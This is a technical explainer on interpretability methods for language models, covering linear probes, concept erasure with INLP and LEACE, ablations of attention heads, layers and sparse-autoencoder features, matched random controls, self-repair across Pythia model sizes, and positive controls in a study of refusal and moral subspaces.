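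Removing one direction could hardly have erased bracket depth, because depth had 11 possible values and a linear probe for 11 classes uses 10 directions. But probe accuracy also recovered when Jiang removed every direction the probe used. Parity has two values, so there is only one such direction to remove.

Ablating a single direction still measures how much the model depends on that direction, but this dependence need not be greatest at the layer where the probe is most accurate. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models on the bracket task and measured the share of each model's above-chance accuracy that the ablation removed. In Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11 (counting from 0), but the ablation had its largest effect at layer 7, where it removed 30%. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where the ablation removed only 0.7%, and the largest effect was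 46%, at layer 19. The standard deviation over four seeds was about 20 percentage points for both of these largest effects, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

### Check that the activations vary along the direction

A direction can also be a poor target because the activations hardly vary along it. Researchers often standardize activations before training a probe, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$. Before ablating the direction in the running model, they have to convert the probe's weights back:

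$$w_h=\frac{w_z}{\sigma}$$

with a separate division for each coordinate. This gives extra weight to the coordinates that vary least.

For example, a probe might give equal weight to two uncorrelated coordinates after standardization, when their original standard deviations are 10 and 0.1. In the original coordinates, the probe's weights are $(0.1, 10)$, which scale to a direction of about $(0.01, 1)$. The activations have a variance of 0.02 along this direction, compared with an average of 50 along a random one. Ablating it changes the activations so little that the drop is likely to be near zero whatever the model uses.

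Jiang calls the variance along a direction its energy, and discards single-direction results if the energy is less than three times that of a random direction. Most probe directions passed, with tens of times the energy of a random direction. Mamba-130M on parity failed, with an average ratio of 1.0 and a maximum of 2.4. Ablation lowered its accuracy by only 0.02%, which a researcher could easily have reported as proof that the model doesn't use the direction.

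The threshold of three is a rule of thumb. Later layers can amplify a low-variance direction, so a direction that fails this check may still be important.

Removing a high-variance direction may damage the model's performance whatever the direction represents, so Jiang also ablated random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. The model then lost at most 0.004 of its above-chance accuracy, so the larger drops from ablating the probe direction were due to that particular direction, not the amount of variance removed.

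### Remove directions until a new probe fails

If a refitted probe still works, the researcher can remove its direction too and continue. This is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced as a way to remove protected attributes from a model's representations. As a test of whether a model needs a variable, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on the layer's activations.
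2. Project the probe's direction, or directions, out of the activations.
3. Train a new probe from scratch on what is left.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance, or until a fixed budget of directions runs out.
5. Run the model with all these directions removed at that layer, and measure its accuracy on the task.

If the columns of a matrix $W$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span everything removed, the ablation in the last step is

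$$h'=h-WW^{\top}h$$

In the two-coordinate example, the second round removes the second coordinate and leaves $(0,0)$. Neither a probe nor the model can then recover $y$.

Removing many directions can damage a model even if they have nothing to do with the variable. Jiang therefore compared each erasure with the removal of a random subspace of the same dimension, and measured both by the relative loss

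$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{ablated accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{chance}}$$

A loss of 0 means that the model is unaffected, and a loss of 1 means that it does no better than chance. In the small models, erasing the variable on the parity and permutation tasks produced a loss between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Erasing random subspaces produced a loss of at most 0.04. In Jiang's main comparison, removing a single direction on the same tasks had produced a loss of at most 0.05. However, an appendix gives average drops of 19% and 32% for two of the architectures on parity, so the contrast may be smaller than the main comparison suggests.

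The reversal also appeared in the two pretrained models, with these averages over four seeds:

| Task and model | Directions removed | Probe accuracy afterwards (chance) | Loss from erasure | Loss from random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.54 (0.50) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.64 (0.50) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.42 (0.09) | 0.92 | 0.42 |
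| Brackets, Mamba-130M | 256 | 0.49 (0.09) | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On parity, ablating a single direction caused a loss of at most 3.6% for Pythia and close to zero for Mamba. From these results alone, a researcher would have concluded that neither model needed the information.

However, most of these erasures were incomplete, since only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance within the limit of 256 directions. If an incomplete erasure causes no loss, the result is uninformative, because the model may be using what remains. A loss far above that from erasing a random subspace does show that the removed directions matter. Jiang treats the measured losses as lower bounds on the loss from a complete erasure, but some of the measured loss may come from removing other information in the same directions.

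The parity result is also less surprising than it looks, because the erased variable was the answer the model had to give. Jiang erased it in the last three layers of Pythia and the last two of Mamba. Only a normalization step and a linear output layer follow the last block. If no linear probe can read the answer there, the output layer can hardly read it either, and the model is almost bound to fail. The parity runs are therefore a useful positive control for the erasure procedure but weak evidence about how the models compute parity.

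One run of a four-layer Mamba model contradicts this expectation. After INLP removed 23 directions, the parity probe scored 0.514, yet the model lost no accuracy. INLP was applied at the last layer, so it's hard to see how the output layer could still recover the answer if the information were gone. The probe may instead have failed to fit.

The bracket task gives better evidence because the variable was readable earlier. In the first layer of the four-layer transformer, removing 32 probe directions worsened performance by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for 32 random directions.

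### Match the number of directions between cells

Running INLP to its own stopping point in each cell removes different numbers of directions, so the losses are not comparable across cells. In the bracket transformer, whose activations have 128 dimensions, INLP reached its limit of 100 directions. Removing them caused a loss of 0.93, but removing a random subspace of the same size caused a loss of 0.59. The gap was much larger at 32 directions, both for this transformer and for the two Mamba architectures. Even at 32 directions, an LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a loss of 0.57 from erasure and 0.28 from removing a random subspace.

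Jiang plots the loss against the number of removed directions, for the probe directions and for random ones, and compares cells at the same number. Models of different widths also need to be compared at the same share of their width, because removing 256 directions takes away half of the 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M but 5% of the 5,120 in Pythia-12B. The full curves allow both comparisons, with each model's own random subspaces as the control.

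Random subspaces with the right dimension may still carry less variance than the directions INLP finds, so erasing the INLP directions may do more general damage. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) erased concepts from BERT and used random erasures matched on energy as controls. Erasing negation at layer 11 reduced the distances between matched pairs of sentences by about 10%, while the energy-matched control changed them by 0.1%. Jiang used controls of this kind for single directions, but not for the subspaces.

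### Amnesic probing and its collateral damage

Jiang credits Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) with combining INLP and a test of the model's behaviour in *Amnesic Probing*. They erased grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well the model still predicted words. They stopped INLP once a new probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of that achieved by always guessing the most common class.

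Some properties that probes could read easily did not matter for BERT's accuracy at predicting words. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but erasing this information left BERT's accuracy at 94%. Erasing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 90%.

The team also checked whether INLP had removed anything else. They gave the model the true labels for the erased property as extra input and retrained its output layer. If only that property was missing, accuracy should recover. Accuracy recovered for parts of speech, but rose only to 74% for syntactic relations such as subject and object. INLP had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase those relations, leaving very little of the original representation.

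*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with INLP and two newer methods. Each entry below gives BERT's word accuracy after erasing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions instead. Before either intervention, accuracy was 94%.

| Erased property | INLP | Mean Projection | LEACE |
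|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relations | 9%, random 5% | 79%, random 94% | 87%, random 94% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 15%, random 5% | 65%, random 94% | 71%, random 94% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73%, random 90% | 87%, random 94% | 90%, random 94% |

With INLP, removing random directions lowered performance more than erasing the property did for two of the three properties, so the drops for those two are not evidence that BERT uses them. The newer methods removed between 12 and 45 directions, compared with 240 to 779 for INLP, and always lowered performance more than their random controls did. Their effects were also much smaller than INLP's. Erasing syntactic relations lowered performance by 85 percentage points with INLP and 7 with LEACE, so a researcher who reports such an effect has to say which method produced it. The results in the table come from single runs, though repeated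 runs gave similar results.

### Erase the difference between group averages

Mean Projection and LEACE need fewer directions because they don't depend on which direction a probe finds. In the two-coordinate example, the average activation is $(0,0)$ when $y=0$ and $(1,1)$ when $y=1$. Mean Projection removes the direction between these averages, which is $(1,1)$ scaled to length 1. This leaves $(0,0)$ for every input, so one step removes both copies of $y$. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to predict as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the other relations between words less.

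*LEACE* (2023) makes the smallest average change to the activations that equalizes the group averages. Equal averages are exactly what it takes to defeat linear probes, because no linear predictor can then achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write the method as

$$h'=h-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$$

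where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. The factor $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ "whitens" the activations by rescaling them to vary equally in all directions. $P$ then picks out the part that lies along the difference between the groups, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ converts this part back to the original scale before the formula subtracts it.

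The formula also shows two weaknesses of the usual ablation, which deletes a direction by simple projection. According to *MidSteer* (2026), this is equivalent to LEACE only when the activations are already whitened and have a mean of zero. To see why the mean matters, suppose activations along $w$ are about 9.5 for singular nouns and 10.5 for plural ones. The usual ablation sets both to 0, which moves every activation by about 10 units to remove a difference of 1. Subtracting $\mu$ before the projection and adding it back afterward moves both groups to 10, a shift of only about half a unit.

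For a variable with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction, however wide the model is, and that is always enough to defeat linear probes on the data used to choose the direction. Jiang attributes the hundreds of directions INLP needed for parity to wider layers storing the variable more redundantly, but the count also reflects how INLP picks its directions. Repeating Jiang's experiments with LEACE would show how much of the losses of 0.71 and 0.89 came from collateral damage.

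Testing LEACE still requires refitting a probe, but on new data. He and colleagues point out that a fully trained logistic probe must score at chance on the examples used to fit the eraser, so a chance score there is uninformative. In the BERT experiments, probes for syntactic relations reached 14% after LEACE, slightly above the 11% from guessing the most common class.

### Information that linear erasure leaves behind

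A model can still use information that no linear probe can detect. Suppose a coordinate is always $0$ when $y=0$, and is $1$ or $-1$ equally often when $y=1$. Both groups average zero, so a trained logistic probe predicts the same probability for every input, but a network that squares the coordinate recovers $y$ exactly. A small drop in performance after LEACE can therefore mean that the model doesn't depend on the variable, or that later layers extract it nonlinearly.

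Information erased at one layer can become linearly readable again at later layers. When Elazar and colleagues erased broad parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers came within about 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. Probes are therefore worth refitting at later layers as well as at the erased one.

Linear erasure can also leave information within subgroups. He et al. studied chest X-rays in which the presence of a chest tube was strongly associated with a collapsed lung. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that when two such binary variables are associated, no edit can make the average representation the same with and without a tube, both overall and within each diagnosis, while keeping a linear signal for the diagnosis. A researcher can check for the same problem in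 a language model by refitting the probe separately on each group of examples that share a correct answer. If the erased variable is associated with the answer, some of the lost accuracy may come from erasing information about the answer itself.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that the probe trained in INLP gave some weight to features other than the intended concept, even in a setting designed to favour that concept. Removing the probe's direction therefore removed part of those features too.

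**Changing the value instead of removing it.** Some researchers doubt that erasing a variable is a meaningful intervention. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, note that an English subject is singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds to activations without grammatical number. They used separate probes, trained on unedited activations, to test edits to BERT's activations. On a scale where 1 means the edit fully achieved its aim, INLP, which erases the variable, scored 0.33. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but pushes the activations towards the opposite number, scored 1.00.

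INLP may have removed the information despite the low score. The team did not retrain the probes on the edited activations and acknowledges that they may have produced confident outputs on inputs unlike their training data. When a variable has no natural "absent" value, switching it to another value, such as from singular to plural, gives a result that is easier to interpret than removing it. For this reason, *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, limited its use of LEACE to medical symptoms, which a patient can lack.

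Newer erasure methods try to work against nonlinear probes too. *Shielded Representations* (2023) repeatedly trains a small neural network to find the variable, then uses its gradients to move each activation to a point where the network can't distinguish the classes. *MANCE* (2026) also uses nonlinear probes and can run after LEACE to remove what LEACE leaves. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) erased gender from representations of short biographies. Three new types of nonlinear classifier then identified gender only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points better than guessing the more common one, but still predicted profession with 73% to 75% accuracy. On two other datasets, the classifiers came within about 7 points of guessing.

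These results cover only the classifiers the researchers tried. Jiang cites earlier work by Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) in which an erasure that prevented one kind of nonlinear probe from recovering the information did not prevent another kind from doing so. When a model loses no accuracy after an erasure, a researcher can conclude at most that the model didn't need the variable in any form the tested probes could detect.

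## Ablating heads, layers and features with matched controls

Researchers also ablate attention heads, layers and single learned features, and measure how much worse the model performs. The effect depends on what they put in the component's place and on how later layers respond. Whether the effect is evidence about that component in particular depends on which other ablations they compare it with.

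### What replaces a removed component

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists four common replacements. Suppose a component outputs one relevant number, and each unit adds one logit to the model's margin for "true" over "false". The output is 6 on a true statement, 4 on a matching false one, and 5 on average. An ablation on the true statement could then use any of these values:

| Replacement | New value | Direct change in margin | Question it answers |
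|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean over reference inputs | 5 | −1 | How much does the model rely on this output differing from the average? |
| Value from another input (resample ablation) | 4 | −2 | How much does the model rely on what distinguishes these two inputs? |
| Optimized constant (optimal ablation) | the constant with the lowest loss | depends on that constant | How well can the model do if the component ignores its input? |

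Setting a component's output to zero can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. In this example, the component always outputs something between 4 and 6, so the later layers were trained with a value of roughly 5. Most of the six logits come from this constant part, which doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. If zeroing the component breaks the model, the cause may be the missing constant rather than the missing information. Huang gives this caveat for the GPT-2 head study, which used only zero ablation.

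Replacing a component's output with its mean can give it a value it never produces. For example, a component that outputs either 10 or −10 has a mean near zero. The mean also depends on the reference inputs. If they all share the task's template, the mean keeps whatever the component contributes to recognizing that template. Replacing the output with its value from another input gives the component a normal value, but one that may conflict with the rest of the sentence. An optimized constant avoids some of the unnecessary damage, but researchers have to fit it again for every component and cell.

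Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place these replacements on a single scale. Their preprint covers four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and GPT-2 small. If a component has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, replacing $a$ with $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2}$$

Leaving the component alone gives a dose of $\lambda=1$, and swapping in the partner's value gives $\lambda=-1$. In the example, replacing the component's value with the mean gives a dose of 0, but replacing it with zero gives $2(5-0)/(4-6)=-5$, far beyond the partner's dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues found that later components responded almost linearly to doses between −1 and 1, but their response flattened at more extreme doses. The dose from zero ablation also varies between prompts and components, so zeroing two heads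 doesn't perturb them equally.

### How closely zero and mean ablation agree

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the two methods on five models with at most 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the indirect object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. The researchers used two attribution methods to select a circuit for each task, made up of either components (heads and MLP blocks) or individual MLP neurons. They then ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks, which gave 180 accuracy drops for each kind of circuit.

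The correlation between the drops from zero ablation and mean ablation was 0.97 for components under both attribution methods, and 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. These circuits were made of units that appeared in at least half of the examples. When the circuits included only neurons that appeared in at least 75% or 85% of the examples, the correlations rose to between 0.91 and 0.98. The paper's main conclusions were the same under both kinds of ablation.

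Zero and mean ablation can give highly correlated results even when the measured effects differ in size. The paper measures a circuit's necessity as the accuracy the model loses when the circuit is ablated, minus the loss from a random ablation of the same size, divided by the model's original accuracy. For one type of neuron circuit in the two Llama models, necessity was 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation but 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation.

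The component ablations were also drastic. For Gemma 2 2B, one attribution method typically selected 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks for a single example. Removing that many blocks will probably ruin the model's accuracy whatever replaces them, so the correlation of 0.97 is weak evidence about single heads. A researcher who ablates one head at a time would do better to run both methods on a sample of heads in each cell.

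### Direct and total effects

Whatever the replacement, the rest of the model can respond to it. Suppose a head adds 2.0 logits to a margin of 5.0. If every other component kept its output, removing the head would leave a margin of 3.0. But a later head that had been subtracting 1.0 now subtracts only 0.2, and a backup head adds 0.6 more than before. The margin after the ablation is

$$5.0-2.0+0.8+0.6=4.4$$

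The head's direct effect is 2.0, but the total effect of removing it is only 0.6. An ablation measures the total effect, so it can make a large contribution look small.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues observed this kind of compensation in factual recall in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). After they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token. Both effects occurred without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and could have explained the redundancy. According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary, Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head, and do so less when that head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda attributed another part of the compensation to normalization and concluded that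 the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the difference between direct and total effects into parts:

$$H=D-R-B-N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution lost and $H$ is the fall in the margin. $R$ is the release of suppression, which occurs when heads that normally lower the answer's score lower it less. $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization. In the example above, $H=2.0-0.8-0.6-0=0.6$.

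They ablated heads that retrieve the correct name in the indirect object task. Removing ten of these heads from GPT-2 XL caused 0.97 logits of compensation, of which 0.32 came from released suppression and 0.51 from other components. Compensation also occurred when they damaged heads without removing them. Rounding the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, a deliberately crude method, reduced the heads' direct contribution by 1.70 logits but the margin by only 0.54.

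Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation does have a single mechanism, which is already at work before the ablation. They measured how much each later direction $r$ supports the model's verdict on whether a statement is true, while they varied the dose applied to one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the dose. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the later direction always opposes the signal from the earlier neurons, and an ablation only removes the signal it was opposing. Of 81 directions, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a reliably positive one. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at held-out doses. However, the team had picked directions that write words related to truth or falsity, and tested them on one kind of task, so opposing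 directions may be less common elsewhere.

This argument changes what counts as a component's normal contribution. In the example, if the suppressing head always removes 0.8 of the 2.0 logits, the first head's net contribution to the intact model is 1.2, which the direct effect of 2.0 overstates. If the backup head responds only to damage, its 0.6 is not part of the intact model's computation, and it makes the total effect understate the net contribution by half. If Ahmad and colleagues are right that most compensation is standing, total effects are less misleading than a comparison with direct effects suggests.

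Researchers can separate these cases by holding later heads at their values from the intact run while ablating the earlier one. The extra damage, compared with ablating the earlier head alone, shows how much the later heads were compensating.

### Compensation across model sizes and training

Gupta and colleagues provide the most direct recent evidence on model size. They adjusted the ablations in six Pythia models to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured the results on 2,000 new prompts. The last column shows the loss of margin when they also kept the main backup heads at their original values. All figures are averages in logits, and a negative loss means the margin grew.

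| Model | Direct contribution removed | Margin lost | Margin lost without backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The three smaller models compensated fully, while the three larger ones lost between 54% and 68% of what the ablation removed. A researcher looking only at the margin would conclude that these heads matter in Pythia-12B but not in Pythia-410M, although their direct contributions were almost equal in the two models.

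One reason is that the smaller models have more suppression to release. On intact runs, the suppressing heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M and 0.2 in Pythia-12B. Holding the backup heads fixed in the largest model raised the loss by 0.30 logits, so they still helped there. But all the responding attention heads together added only 0.07 logits. The team suggests that some heads' responses may cancel others', but has not tested this.

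The results don't establish a general trend, because they come from one task and one trained model per size, and the change in the table looks more like a jump between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady one. A second model family, OPT, showed a similar pattern when the team rounded the heads' weights. But when they removed half of Pythia's heads at random, compensation did not change consistently with size.

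Even less is known about how compensation changes during training. Gupta and colleagues measured suppression at about ten checkpoints in each of four Pythia models. It broadly followed how far the middle layers overshot the final margin, which fits the idea that suppression develops to correct an overshoot. They left out the intermediate checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B and 12B because they couldn't confirm where the files came from. They also didn't ablate heads at each checkpoint, so their measurements on intact runs show how much suppression a model could release but not how much it actually compensated. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) tracks compensation after ablation during training and shows it emerging, but in toy models.

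If a head's total effect grows between two checkpoints, the head may be contributing more or the model may be compensating less. Measuring the head's direct contribution at both checkpoints helps to tell these apart.

### Select heads on one half of the data and test them on the other

Choosing the heads with the largest effects and reporting those same effects exaggerates them, just as picking the best-scoring layer exaggerates a probe's accuracy. Huang avoided this problem in GPT-2 small by dividing the 200 copying prompts into two halves before measuring any head:

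1. On the first half, ablate each of the 144 heads separately and select the five whose removal lowers the log-probability of the right word most.
2. On the second half, measure the average effect of removing each of these five heads on its own.
3. Compare this average with those of 1,000 random sets of five heads.
4. Compare it with those of 1,000 further sets that have the same number of heads in each layer but contain none of the selected heads.

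The selected heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats (units of log-probability with natural logarithms). The random sets averaged 0.029 nats and the layer-matched sets 0.051. None of the 2,000 control sets reached 0.412, so the p-value for each comparison was about 0.001, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws. The full ranking of heads was almost the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

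Matching by layer was important because four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where a change can affect everything that follows. If removing any head from those layers were equally disruptive, the layer-matched sets would have shown similar effects. Huang had already measured the effect of removing each of the 144 heads individually, so each control set only required averaging five existing numbers. Because the measurements came from individual removals, the result applies only to heads removed one at a time. Removing all five together could have a very different effect if some of them compensate for the others.

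**Task specificity.** Ablating a head can have a larger effect than ablating these controls because the head matters for every task. Huang therefore subtracted the heads' effect on simple addition from their effect on copying. The effect on copying was 0.139 nats larger, so removing the heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27 nats. About 8% of random sets of heads had a difference at least as large ($p=0.078$).

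Huang then ran a larger test with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the outcome. The selected heads still beat both controls, but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 nats ($p=0.274$). If the first result had been a real effect obscured by a small sample, more prompts should have made it clearer. DistilGPT2 did show a specific effect, with a difference of 0.492 nats ($p=0.001$).

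Addition is a poor comparison task because GPT-2 small cannot do it, so a lower log-probability for the right sum needn't mean that the heads help the model add. Subtracting nats on one task from nats on another also assumes that a nat means the same on both. A fairer test would use a second task that the model does about as well as it copies.

### Match controls on more than number

A common control is to ablate randomly chosen components of the same number and type, but a circuit whose removal does more damage than this control isn't necessarily specific to one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removing a task's circuit usually did more damage than removing a matched random set. Yet with one attribution method, removing a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For neuron circuits, the gap was 29.4 points.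 The component circuits for different tasks were mostly the same MLP blocks, which the models apparently need for almost everything.

Another task's circuit is therefore a stricter control than a random set, but it still requires a measure that ablation can change. The same paper tried to measure necessity over the training of OLMo-2-1B and found the results hard to interpret, because the model's accuracy was near chance for most of it.

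Random controls can also mislead when a few components matter far more than the rest. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied models with fewer than a billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 24 layers, 6 with ordinary attention and 18 with a faster variant called linear attention. They compared bypassing all 6 ordinary attention layers with bypassing 6 random layers.

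Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 0.210 after the targeted removal and 0.206 after the random ones. Several of the scores were at or near chance, which left little room for a difference. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, differed much more, rising from 7.6 to 625 after the targeted removal and to an average of 41,154 after the five random ones. Borobia and colleagues think this suggests that targeted removal may be less damaging, but they warn that the random results vary widely.

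One of the five random draws accounts for almost all of the average perplexity. It included the model's first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged about 350. A typical random removal was therefore less damaging than the targeted one, the opposite of what the averages suggest. The first layer has linear attention, so the targeted removal could never include it. A control that excluded this layer would make the comparison fairer, and more draws would show the full spread. With so few draws, the median is also more informative than the mean.

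The strictest random controls damage the model as much as the ablation they are compared with. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which presents a method for finding backup heads, searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real circuit's main heads in depth, damage when removed, and effect on the model's output. Removing the real heads let the method identify the backup heads with an AUROC of about 0.94. Removing the matched sets instead gave an AUROC of 0.40, no better than chance. The backup heads therefore responded to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

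*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a vision model. Its controls disturb the activations at the same positions and by the same amount as an ablation, but the disturbance is unrelated to what the removed block computed. One control keeps the size of every change but flips signs. Compensation depended on what the removed block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

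### Token position and perturbation size for features

Many researchers ablate units smaller than heads or neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary, called a feature or latent, has a fixed direction $d$ and an activation $a$ that is zero at most tokens. Ablating it subtracts its contribution from the residual stream:

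$$h'=h-a\,d$$

A feature may be active at hundreds of tokens, but researchers usually measure its effect at the token where it is most active. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026), a single-author preprint on two Gemma models of about 1 and 2 billion parameters, points out that the SAE determines which token that is. Two SAEs can represent the same feature but activate it most strongly in different sentences, so a comparison between them may measure the feature in two different contexts.

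Noël trained six SAEs on each model from the same starting weights, changing one training choice at a time, so that features with the same number were comparable. Any two SAEs selected the same token for only 13.9% of features on Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% on Gemma 3 1B. On Gemma 2 2B, agreement fell from 18.1% with 96 text sequences to 10.0% with 1,536, because there were more candidate tokens. Agreement was higher among Google's published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but no pair selected the same token for more than 48% of its matched features.

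The choice of tokens created apparent disagreements between SAEs about how important particular features were. When each SAE used its own tokens, these disagreements made up 7.6% of the variance in measured effects on Gemma 2 2B and 11.9% on Gemma 3 1B. When all six SAEs used the same tokens, the shares fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. A different rule for choosing the shared tokens left 6.3% on Gemma 3 1B, so part of the improvement on that model came from the selection rule.

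Testing SAEs on the same tokens makes them comparable, but no single token represents a feature well. In an earlier analysis of Gemma 2 2B, differences between tokens for the same feature and SAE made up 67.4% of the variance. A researcher can choose several tokens in advance and report the spread of effects. These should exclude the first token of a text, because its activations are unusually large and SAEs reconstruct them badly.

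**Perturbation size.** Ablating a feature changes the residual stream by $a\,d$, a vector whose length differs between features. Suppose ablating feature A changes the stream by 2 units and the model's output distribution by 0.02, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, while ablating feature B changes the stream by 6 units and the output distribution by 0.03. B has the larger effect, but A has twice the effect per unit of change in the stream.

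Dividing each feature's effect by the length of its perturbation reversed the result of one of Noël's comparisons. Noël compared the least frequently active features of a trained SAE with equally rare features from a random, untrained dictionary, using the median ratio of a trained feature's effect to a random one's. For raw effects, the ratio was 0.683 (95% interval 0.459 to 0.961), so the trained features seemed less important. After the division, it was 1.687 (95% interval 1.171 to 2.498), so they seemed more important. Both results used the same 40 trained and 35 random features.

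The raw effect of an ablation measures what the model loses without the feature. Dividing that effect by the size of the perturbation measures how sensitive the model is to the feature's direction. Noël recommends reporting the divided effect, but it still depends on size. For small perturbations, Kullback–Leibler divergence grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's size, so halving the perturbation cuts the raw effect to about a quarter and the divided effect to about half. A more direct control is to subtract a random vector of the same length at the same token. If this has as large an effect as the ablation, the result reflects the size of the change and not the feature.

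## Testing an instrument on cases with known answers

Random controls show what an instrument outputs when nothing relevant has changed, but not whether it would detect a real effect. A kitchen scale stuck at zero, for example, still gives the right reading when the pan is empty. Researchers therefore need to check both that the instrument detects an effect they know is there and that it detects none in random material that matches the real case in everything else that could affect the reading.

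An instrument's low readings are not evidence that an effect is absent if it misses the effect where it is known to exist, and its high readings are not evidence that the effect is present if it also finds it in random material. Reblitz-Richardson ran into both problems while studying how models represent morality and refusal.

### A positive control below the random null

Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know whether a model's refusal direction lies inside its "moral subspace", a three-dimensional space built from differences between average activations on contrasting moral texts. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, a direction $d$ of length 1 has the score

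$$s(d)=\lVert Q^{\top}d\rVert$$

This is the length of the part of $d$ inside the subspace. It equals 1 if $d$ lies entirely inside and 0 if $d$ is perpendicular to it.

For the positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left out one moral direction at a time and scored it against the subspace. These directions belong in the subspace, so they should score high. The null distribution came from random directions with the same covariance as the residual stream. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a companion paper by the same author, a direction counts as inside the subspace only if its score exceeds the null's 95th percentile by at least 0.05. The code computes the null before it scores the refusal direction, so that direction's score can't influence the threshold.

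The test failed in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct at the control token just before the model's reply. The moral directions, which belong to the moral subspace, scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557. A low score at this token, such as 0.3 for the refusal direction, would therefore not show that a direction lies outside the subspace.

The cause was that activations at this token vary along very few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

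$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix are the variances along its principal axes. The following examples have the same total variance:

| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16² / 64 = 4 |
| 13, 1, 1, 1 | 16² / 172 = 1.5 |
| 16, 0, 0, 0 | 16² / 256 = 1 |

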